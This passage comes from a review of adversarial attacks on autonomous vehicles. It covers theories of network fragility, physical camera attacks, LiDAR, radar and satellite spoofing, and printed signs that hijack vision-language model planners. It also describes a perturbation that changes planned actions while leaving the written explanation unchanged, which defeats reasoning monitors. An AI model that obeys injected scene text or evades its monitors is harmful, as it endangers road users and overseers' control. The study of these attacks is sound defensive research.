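where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two units and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constants that the units add. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the initial weights. The denominator keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of *t*. The boundary therefore does approach 0, at the rate 1/ln *t*. Halving the remaining error means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

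The boundary starts at 0 under a common way of choosing the initial weights. Training first pushes it away from 0 and then brings it back very slowly. In more than 10% of the runs that learned to classify both examples, the numerator settled at 1 or more. Such a run would need at least 10⁴⁰ training steps to come within 0.01 of the best boundary.

This theorem shows that improvement is slow, but it explains little about severe fragility. With a numerator of 1 and the learning rate used in the experiments, the boundary would be less than 0.1 from the ideal position after a million steps, so the network would keep over 90% of the best possible margin. Image classifiers fail at perturbations far smaller than this would suggest. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better because they may contain the same slow dynamics, but have not proved it.

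Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) also give evidence that the training method matters, in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained small networks one layer at a time. At each layer, the loss controlled how far apart images of different classes were, relative to images of the same class. The resulting networks were about as accurate as conventionally trained ones and lost accuracy more slowly under attack. However, the main experiments used only random noise and the one-step fast gradient sign method, which are weak tests of a defence.

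Robust solutions may also be hard to reach for reasons unrelated to implicit bias. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* cites proofs that robust training can require far more data than ordinary training, and in some cases far more computation.

### Features that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary images contain two kinds of pattern that help predict their class. Robust features, such as the outline of an ear, still point to the right class after a small perturbation. Non-robust features are faint patterns that people do not recognise, and a small perturbation can make them point to the wrong class. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses both.

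Their best-known experiment tests this with deliberately wrong labels. The researchers perturbed a photograph of a dog, for example, until a network labelled it "cat", then put it in a new training set under "cat". To a person, almost every label in the finished set was wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set correctly classified many ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The dog's visible shape could not have taught it what cats look like, so the perturbation must have carried real information about cats.

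*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment in two versions. In one, the wrong label is random, so only the non-robust features predict it. In the other, the wrong label depends on the original class, so the network could also learn to connect the dog's shape with the label "cat". Networks learned usable non-robust features in both versions, even though they could have relied on the misleading shapes in the second. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network.

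Different networks may learn the same faint patterns from the same kind of images, which would also explain why attacks transfer between them. On this view, the patterns are real features of the data that people happen not to use, so the network is not mistaken in learning them.

The experiment shows that some perturbations carry such information, but not that all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights rather than any predictive pattern. There would be little reason to expect these to transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns should be called features at all. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The theory also doesn't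 explain how a network stores these patterns, which is the subject of more recent work.

### Superposition

Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. Many researchers think that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent seven features if their directions spread out like the spokes of a wheel. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, this is called superposition.

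The cost is interference. If feature *i* has the direction **v**ᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength *a*ᵢ, then reading out feature *j* gives

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ)

with the sum running over all the other features. For directions at right angles, the products are zero and the reading is exact. In superposition some of them are not, but an ordinary image contains few of the possible features at once, so the error stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that natural images never contain, and the errors add up.

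Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network first multiplies the input by a matrix **W**ₑ, which squeezes it into fewer dimensions than there are classes. It then computes each class's score by comparing the result with that class's direction **w**. To change the answer from class *j* to class *k*, an attacker wants to raise the difference between the two scores. A perturbation *δ* raises it by (**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ) · **W**ₑ*δ*. For a given L2 norm of *δ*, this product is largest when

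*δ* ∝ **W**ₑᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

where the superscript T marks the transposed matrix. Each input value thus changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the two classes, even if it is evidence for a third, unrelated class.

The researchers compared this formula with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was about 0. The formula holds for any linear network of this form, with or without superposition, so this match is weaker evidence about the role of superposition than a control experiment the researchers ran. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at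 right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tested.

Changes in the training data raised the share of attacks that transferred between networks from 5% to 98%. When the input values were independent of one another, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and few attacks transferred. When the values came in linked pairs, a third of attacks transferred. When a single overall pattern governed which classes appeared together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and almost every attack transferred. The arrangements can be rotated relative to each other without affecting this result, because the formula depends only on the angles between directions. Networks trained on similar data can therefore have the same weaknesses even if their weights differ.

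Results for image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layers of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and used the class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". When 10 classes were represented in 2 dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, while accuracy on clean images rose from 59% to 89%. Interference in the final layer therefore explains attacks well only when the network has far fewer dimensions than classes.

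A designer can cause such cramping unintentionally. As the researchers increased weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, even though the network had no narrow layer built in. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

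Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability rose. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and also reduced superposition. Against this trend, vulnerability dropped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

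In ResNet18, a full-sized image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the level of superposition in such a network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by training a second network to break ResNet18's activity down into separate features. This worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, as one would expect if those contained less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the improvement, but there may be one.

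Their theory suggests a different explanation for the mislabelled-photograph experiment. A perturbation towards "cat" activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with "cat", and a new network can learn from this mixture. The faint patterns would then be by-products of how the first network stores ordinary features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two theories differently, arguing that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network gives up its non-robust features and has fewer left to store. Elimadi trained networks with 20 units to reproduce generated data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. With ordinary training, they dropped none at the two highest levels.

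The result is clear partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The "non-robust" features were 30 times weaker than the others, so a perturbation could easily overwhelm them, and losing one added little to the error. The four levels also came from the range in which the effect was known to occur. It is an open question whether adversarial training discards features in the same way in a network that recognizes road signs.

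### Regions that fill the image space

Other researchers have studied the whole set of images that a network classifies as, say, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence exceeded 90%. They estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in.

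The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the method of estimation. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies exponentially more images as cats, for example, than a person would, and most of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

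If a network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it passes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog has a "cat" image nearby. This would explain adversarial examples. The group tested the idea on 18 networks with different degrees of robustness. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those regions. Even the most robust networks had regions with about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for photographs by the same measure. Some samples looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer, but only in these networks' lowest-dimensional classes.

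Salvatore and colleagues use these findings to criticise earlier theories. They argue that the linear account has trouble explaining why many small steps work better than one large step, and that non-robust features do not explain why robust networks shrink the entire region instead of just ignoring certain patterns. The geometric theorems concern the dimension of the image space or of the data, which nobody can change, whereas training can alter the dimension of a network's own regions.

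The high measured dimension may be partly another sign of vulnerability rather than its cause. If a network's "cat" region lies close to every noise image, samples that start from noise will stop almost where they began, and they will vary in nearly as many directions as the noise does. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the researchers measured only a collection of photographs, and a person would also accept drawings and grainy pictures as cats.

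### What is proved, and what human vision adds

The four claims differ in how firmly they are established.

| Claim | Theorems | Experimental findings | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier is vulnerable | True if images are spread out enough, or come from a smooth generator with many random inputs | Tested networks fail far below the theoretical limit | Whether real images meet the conditions |
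| The usual designs are vulnerable | True for most convolutional networks with random weights, under limits on depth, width and type of unit | None needed for the theorem | What training does to this weakness |
| Gradient descent picks fragile solutions | Proofs in both directions for simple settings; very slow convergence with two units | Layer-by-layer training helps small networks against weak attacks | Whether the proofs carry over to large networks |
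| Learned features are the cause | A formula for the best attack on a two-layer linear network | Networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images; superposition and vulnerability rise and fall together in small networks | How much of the weakness this explains in large networks |

Human vision is relevant mainly to the claim that any classifier must be vulnerable, because the theorems apply to brains too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if natural images came from a smooth generator with very many random inputs, small perturbations would have to mislead people as well. So if human vision is robust, real images do not meet that condition, and the theorem does not rule out a robust machine. Their own generator, which has 100 random inputs, is consistent with robust human vision because the predicted perturbations are large.

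People are probably more robust than current networks, since perturbations that mislead a network usually leave a person's answer unchanged. But attackers compute those perturbations from a network's gradients, and nobody can compute the gradients of a human visual system. Salvatore and colleagues allow for this by following their statement that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision with the weaker claim that the perturbations which fool networks do not fool humans. Human vision therefore shows that a system can recognise a stop sign without the particular weaknesses of today's networks, but it does not prove that a system can withstand every small perturbation.

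## How do patterns, light and written signs mislead a vehicle's cameras?

An attacker at the roadside can use paper, paint or light to change the scene in front of the camera, but cannot set pixel values directly. The lens, sensor and camera software turn that scene into an image. A change of one or two brightness steps can mislead a network if the attacker edits the image file, but printing would erase it.

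In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the perturbation, making the object that carries it, capturing that object with the camera, and the attack itself. They note that physical perturbations usually have to be much larger than digital ones to still work after the camera captures them.

### What a pattern has to survive

Coarse patterns are more likely than fine ones to mislead a camera from far away, because distance removes fine detail. An object of width *W* at a distance *Z* covers about *f* · *W*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a sign 75 cm wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. A stripe 2 cm wide covers two pixels at 10 metres, but at 50 metres it covers less than half a pixel and blends with whatever is next to it.

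The viewing angle also changes as the car approaches, which squeezes the pattern sideways. Sun and shade can alter a sign's brightness by far more than the perturbation does. The camera adjusts exposure and colour balance to suit the whole scene, so the same ink produces different pixel values on different days. Motion blur and image compression remove more detail.

Printers add a limit of their own, because they cannot reproduce every colour that a gradient calculation might call for. Ji and colleagues describe a common remedy, the non-printability score, which the attacker adds to the loss. For a pixel of colour *p*, the score is

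Π |*p* − *c*|

where the product runs over a set of colours *c* that the printer can produce. The score is zero if *p* is one of them and grows as *p* moves away from all of them, so the optimisation settles on colours that survive printing.

### Optimising for the average view

Attackers handle the remaining variation with a method called expectation over transformations. Instead of looking for a perturbation that works on one image, they look for one that works on average over many altered versions of it:

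minimise over *δ*: E[ *L*( *f*( *t*(*x* + *M* · *δ*) ), *y*\* ) ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an image of the clean object, *δ* is the perturbation, and *M* is a mask that confines it to the part the attacker can cover. The transformation *t* is a random combination of changes in distance, angle, brightness and so on, E is the average over these combinations, and *y*\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. To hide an object, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the correct answer. In practice, a program draws a batch of random transformations, averages their gradients and uses the result to update *δ*, much as in projected gradient descent.

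Suppose one pattern misleads the model with 99% probability from one viewpoint and 5% from each of nine others, while a second pattern does so with 70% probability from each of the ten. The method favours the second pattern because the first averages only about 14%, even though the first works better from its best viewpoint.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested written signs meant to lure a drone to an unsafe roof, and found a trade-off between success on the images used to optimise a sign and success on new ones. Signs that were each optimised for a single image succeeded 84% of the time on those images and 48% on new ones. A sign optimised over a set of images succeeded 73% of the time on that set and 71% on new images.

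The average covers only the conditions the attacker included, so a pattern optimised for daylight may not work under headlights. A pattern that has to work in all conditions is likely to be bigger and easier to notice.

Eykholt and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of an attack using road signs in 2018. According to Ji and colleagues, Eykholt's team modelled the physical variation a sign undergoes, computed a perturbation that would withstand it, and printed the perturbation as black and white stickers. When attached to real signs, the stickers misled sign classifiers. The stickers were plainly visible, but a driver might well have taken them for vandalism.

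The method still works on newer networks, at least at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used it to make two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real speed limit sign. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances and gave each photograph to four networks. Networks with ordinary training read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, even though the bars had been optimised against other models. The longest distance was 4.6 metres, but a moving car must read a sign from much farther away.

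### Patterns on and beside signs

Ji and colleagues confined their patches to the edge of a sign, away from the digits or arrow that drivers look at. They trained a network to generate patches that fit the sign's outline, with a loss that penalised patches that looked different from the sign's colours and textures or that left the target model's answer correct. The highest success rate was 90%. Printed versions also worked from several distances and angles, but the targets were standalone sign-recognition models, with no vehicle involved. A driver glancing at the number would probably miss the patch, though someone inspecting the sign might find it.

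An appearing attack, which makes the system detect an object that is not there, needs only a surface in view of the camera, such as a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, whereas altering a sign requires access to that sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign detectors classify as stop or speed limit signs. They warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision.

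The attack uses a text-to-image diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written description. The attack also guides the picture towards images that the sign detector labels as the chosen sign, and uses CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, to guide it away from features that would make a person recognise the sign.

This second form of guidance matters because a picture that people also read as a stop sign is not an adversarial example. An earlier method that used a diffusion model often produced such pictures. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants identified its pictures as traffic signs.

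The new pictures succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types, and in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of two production car brands. The method depends on the image generator's knowledge of the sign. When the attack relied on that knowledge alone, it succeeded 82.2% of the time for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs, which were missing from the generator's training data. Ma and colleagues added reference images and style descriptions to compensate for such missing knowledge.

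### Patterns on the road and on other cars

Lane-keeping software estimates where the lane runs and steers towards its centre. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) cites an attack that Sato, Shen and colleagues published in 2021, in which a patch on the road shifts this estimate so that the car steers out of its lane. The patch looks like dirt, so a driver would have little reason to suspect it.

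A small heading error can take a car out of its lane if it persists. At 72 km/h, a car whose heading is off by one degree moves sideways by about 35 cm every second. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 85 cm to spare on each side and would reach the line in about two and a half seconds. Sustaining the error is difficult for the attacker because the patch has to keep working as the car drifts and its camera sees the patch from new positions.

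End-to-end planners may have no separate lane estimate to attack, but patterns can still affect them. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, without printing a patch or using a real car. One planner, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision in 4.9% of cases without the patch and 22.8% with it. A patch with a random texture had no systematic effect, so the optimised pattern caused the harm, not merely the presence of an unfamiliar object. In one drive the researchers examined closely, none of the planners left the road or entered the wrong lane. The patches mainly caused them to hit whatever was ahead.

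Distance estimates have a different weakness, which needs no optimisation. A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If *B* is the distance between the cameras and *d* is the shift between the two images in pixels, the distance to the object is

*Z* = *f* · *B*/*d*

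To find *d*, the software must match each part of the left image with the same part of the right one. On a striped surface, every stripe looks like the next, so several matches fit equally well. With *f* at 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, the back of a car 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If stripes on it repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 10 and 30 pixels fit just as well, which would put the car 30 or 10 metres away.

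The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities found the same weakness in all the sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models they tested. In a driving scenario, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A small pattern in the right place made the perception system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking.

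The group tested the attack in simulations and on a real vehicle at a test facility, but the university's announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably it works. People can see the pattern, but stripes are common enough to attract little attention. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. Unlike this stereo problem, adversarial patches are very unlikely to arise by chance.

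### Light that people cannot see

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of human vision. A filter can block this light, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) say in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that carmakers often leave the filter out because it costs money and makes it harder for cameras to see in the dark and detect lane markings.

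Zimmer and colleagues project near-infrared light through a mask onto a sign. A person sees the ordinary sign, but in the camera image the lit areas change colour, mainly in the red channel, while the masked areas look normal. The attacker can control only one kind of colour shift, which gives much less freedom than printing, and the projection is too imprecise to control single pixels. The researchers therefore search for an arrangement of larger squares, using only the model's scores, and average over changes in brightness, alignment and viewing angle.

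An attacker can aim for a particular wrong sign, which earlier infrared attacks did not reliably allow. In real-world tests with varying light, distances and angles, including some with a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h, success rates reached 100% in the best cases. The equipment cost less than 50 US dollars. But the attack fails if the camera has an effective infrared filter, and Zimmer and colleagues assumed a car that relies on vision alone. They informed several suppliers and carmakers, including Mobileye, Mercedes and Tesla.

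### Light that exploits the camera's timing

Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image one row of pixels after another. If a lamp flashes for a tenth of the readout time and the exposure is very short, only about a tenth of the rows contain the extra light, and a bright stripe appears across the image. To a person, a lamp that flickers fast enough seems to shine steadily.

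Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, review studies in which such stripes acted as adversarial patterns, erased objects or made a traffic light appear to show a different signal. To place a stripe on a particular object, an attacker usually has to match the flashes to the camera's readout, which is hard to do with a passing car.

Domeke and colleagues' own attack needs less precision. It targets high-dynamic-range imaging, which lets cameras capture scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. Many cameras do this by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones do so in shadows.

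The merging works only if the light stays the same throughout. An exposure that lasts for a time *T* records roughly *E* · *T* + *q*, where *E* is the brightness of the scene and *q* is any extra light that arrives from the attacker's flashes. The camera divides by *T* to compare the exposures, which gives

*E* + *q*/*T*

Without flashes, *q* is zero and all exposures give the same brightness estimate. Flashes fall unevenly across the exposures, so the estimates differ. For example, if *E* is 1 and an exposure of 8 units of time receives 24 units of extra light, its estimate is 4, while an exposure that the flashes missed still gives 1.

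The merged picture can come out darker than it would with no flashes. One plausible reason is that the software discards the overexposed long exposure and keeps only a short one, which contains almost no detail in the shadows. Manufacturers keep this software secret, so the explanation may vary between cameras.

Domeke and colleagues tested eight cameras, including security cameras and phones. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, as did a third of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera switched to its low-visibility response in all 10 trials with the attack, but in none of the 10 with steady light or the 10 with randomly timed flashes, so neither brightness nor flicker alone explains the result. Other cameras produced images that were too bright or had low contrast.

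The driving test ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, outdoors on its own hardware. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became severely dark, and at worst the contrast between the cone and its background fell by about 91%. The display also stopped showing the planned path. Domeke and colleagues do not say which part of the software was responsible. Because the equipment was stationary, the test provides no evidence of what a moving car would do.

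The attack worked best at night, from close by and with the lamp pointed almost straight at the camera. It does not affect newer sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same time. An onlooker could notice the lamp, unlike the infrared pattern, but would not see that the camera's picture had gone dark.

### Signs that models read as instructions

A conventional detector assigns labels from a fixed list, so a placard with words on it is at most an unknown object. A vision-language model instead converts the camera image into the same internal format as text and passes both to a language model, which can answer questions about the scene or choose an action. Some experimental cars and drones use vision-language models because these models can reason about situations their developers did not foresee. The models can also read text in the scene, and nothing in the image distinguishes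 a road authority's sign from one held up by a stranger.

Burbano and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this to take over the vehicle's decisions. They assumed the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model and can query it, but has no access to its weights. A second language model proposed short phrases, and the researchers tried each one on a set of images. An optimiser then chose the phrase and colours that produced the attacker's intended answer in as many images as possible. This applies the idea behind expectation over transformations to words.

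They attacked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, in several settings. The first three rows of the table show results on images the optimiser had not used. The "without" figures show how often the models gave the attacker's answer when no sign was present.

| Task and setting | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, without | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving decisions, real road photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
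| Drone choosing a roof to land on, simulated images | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a police car, simulated images | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The results for InternVL are harder to interpret than those for GPT-4o, because InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without a sign. On road photographs, the uncertainty ranges with and without the sign overlap. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a full simulated flight, in which the drone's movement changed what its camera recorded. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with one.

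None of these tests used a full-sized car. The driving software, based on a system called DriveLM, answered questions about photographs, and the robot car was a small laboratory vehicle. The models were off-the-shelf products without special training for driving.

People can see and read these signs, so a bystander at a pedestrian crossing who noticed a placard there telling cars to proceed might report it. The attacker can remove the sign afterwards, or write it in a language that few people nearby understand.

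### Why the wording matters

The signs affect the model through the meaning of their words. When Burbano and colleagues wrote the command in Chinese, in Spanish or in a mixture of Spanish and English, the model still selected a left turn. These signs have almost no shapes in common, so the model cannot have been responding to one particular pattern of pixels.

The model's explanations are consistent with this. In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision, but also that the sign suggested it was safe to move forward. The model described the scene correctly but gave the sign more weight than the obstacle, whereas a small pixel perturbation typically makes a model misidentify an object.

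Colour can also affect whether the attack succeeds. In the landing task with GPT-4o, optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 26%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 73%. Colours may affect how easily the model reads the text or how much weight it gives the words. In the search for the police car, wording accounted for nearly all of the success. Optimised colours with poorly chosen words never succeeded, while well-chosen words succeeded 87% of the time in plain colours and 92% in optimised ones.

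In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compare the two weaknesses more directly. On an image-editing task, they used the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL, to compute pixel noise that would make it follow an attacker's goal. The noise succeeded 94% of the time on that model and about 1% of the time on GPT-4o. Written instructions worked better on GPT-4o, where the most effective wording succeeded 29% of the time, compared with less than 6% on Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary image compression cut the success of the noise on Qwen2.5-VL to under 4%, whereas text usually remains legible after compression. The comparison is incomplete because nobody outside OpenAI can compute noise directly against GPT-4o, but it does show that resistance to one attack does not imply resistance to the other.

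The problem is older than driving models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) traces it to CLIP, which represents pictures and words in one common space, so a printed word can affect the output more than the object it is attached to. It cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. If a model also chooses actions, the text can affect what it does as well as how it labels objects. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a study of robot arms, tested attacks that depend on the system interpreting language: notes that posed as ordinary labels, redefined the task, claimed to come from an authority or contradicted the operator.

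### Newer models and slower decisions

A model that reads text better is not necessarily easier to hijack. Chang and colleagues tested seven models and found that GPT-5 recognised text in images well but seldom acted on it. In one comparison, it followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. A car that ignored text this consistently would be hard to hijack with a placard, but it might also drive past a "Road Closed" sign. In another of their tests, a model without added defences made this mistake when shown an edited street photograph. In a similar photograph, a billboard advertisement with an arrow made the undefended model turn right when it had been told to drive ahead. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

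Text was also used in a 2026 competition to attack driving models through images from six cameras. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes how one team combined local blur with characters scattered across the images. The competition used only digital images.

A sign can do harm by delaying a vehicle's decision, even if the decision stays the same. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) looked for texts that make a model reason for longer before it answers. A model's response time grows roughly in proportion to the number of words it generates, so a sign that raises an irrelevant dilemma can delay the vehicle's action. On 3,000 road photographs, the strongest text made the model used to develop the texts almost seven times slower. The largest slowdowns for the other two models were 3.1 and 2.2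 times. Random text had almost no effect.

A printed sign in front of a stationary robot car in an office slowed the three models by factors of 2.0 to 4.7. The sign was in plain view and readable, but its content would have puzzled a human reader. In one example, a response took 48 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for random text. Even 8 seconds is far too slow for emergency braking, so the attack mainly threatens designs that use a language model for slower decisions, such as whether to proceed at a junction, and that have no time limit after which the car switches to a simpler method.

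One possible safeguard is to monitor the model's written reasoning. This could catch attacks like those Burbano and colleagues demonstrated, where the explanation cites the sign. But *Say the Same, Act Differently* describes a pixel perturbation that changes a driving model's planned action and leaves its written explanation identical word for word, so a monitor that checks only the explanation would not detect it. The method searches for image changes that strongly affect the planned action but hardly affect the text.

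A more basic problem with filtering out text is that it also removes useful instructions. In Chang and colleagues' image-editing tests, a filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading one and every helpful one. Burbano and colleagues make a similar point about roadworks, where people direct traffic with signs that aren't on any map. Autonomous cars already struggle to understand these signs, and reading them is one reason to put a language model in the car.

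## Can other sensors be deceived, and does combining them help?

A printed pattern that misleads a camera may have no effect on a sensor that measures distance instead of colour. Many autonomous cars therefore carry LiDAR, radar and satellite positioning as well as cameras, and combine their data, a technique called sensor fusion. However, an attacker can imitate or drown out the signal that each of these sensors relies on.

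### How the sensors measure

A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and times their return. A pulse that comes back after a time *t* has hit something at a distance of *c* · *t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a round trip of 200 nanoseconds corresponds to a distance of 30 metres. The measurements form a point cloud, in which each point marks where a pulse hit a surface. A basic receiver can't distinguish the LiDAR's own returning pulse from someone else's at the same wavelength. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo, the surface appears 15 metres too close.

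Radar detects objects by measuring echoes of radio waves. An attacker can fake an object by transmitting a copy of the radar's signal with a chosen delay, or drown out real echoes with a strong enough signal. Attackers can estimate the signal's pattern by observing it, according to *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Specially made passive tags, which need no transmitter, can also make false objects appear or hide real ones. False echoes can affect automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which often depend on radar.

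A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. In a carry-off attack, the false signals first match the real ones, then gradually overpower them and shift the calculated position, avoiding a suspicious jump. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can usually control the false position only to within metres.

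### False points in the LiDAR data

An injection attack adds false points that look like an object. To draw a chosen shape, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire each pulse. Early attacks produced about 10 false points in 2017 and 200 by 2020. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000, so these attacks also had to exploit weaknesses in the object detector. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports injecting more than 6,000 points, enough to draw a whole car, into the VLP-16, the rotating LiDAR used in most earlier studies.

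The VLP-16 was also the only one of the seven LiDARs tested on which the researchers could arrange false points into a chosen shape. Most of the newer models randomise the timing of their pulses. Another uses pulse fingerprinting, which makes its pulses recognisable to the receiver, apparently by the gap between two pulses in a pair. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but the features also hinder attackers. One newer sensor still registered 19,182 false points, but the random timing scattered them over tens of metres.

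In simulations, randomised timing cut the average success of injection attacks from at least 88% to at most 34% for most detectors. Fingerprinting, at the strength measured on the real sensor, cut success by only about 3 percentage points, because about 100 well-placed points were usually enough to create a false car.

Attackers can also disturb a LiDAR's electronics with electromagnetic interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested this on five commercial models. The interference injected over 16,000 points into the VLP-16, switched off two models and hid an object from 5 metres away. The attack needs no precise aiming, but a car at speed covers 5 metres in a fraction of a second.

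### Missing points at 60 km/h

A removal attack makes a real object disappear from the point cloud. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses, which the LiDAR records in place of the real echoes, so the points that should outline a pedestrian appear at random positions instead. The attacker doesn't need to predict the LiDAR's timing, so randomising it does little to prevent the attack.

Fingerprinting gives more protection. Flooding removed at most about 20% of the points on two sensors that use it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues then used partial knowledge of the scan to concentrate the flood on the moments when the LiDAR measured the target (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). This adaptive attack removed 96% of the points on one sensor and all of them on the other.

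The researchers tested both attacks on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. Earlier tests on moving vehicles had reached only 5 km/h. The table shows how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack and how often the attack hid the pedestrian at 60 km/h.

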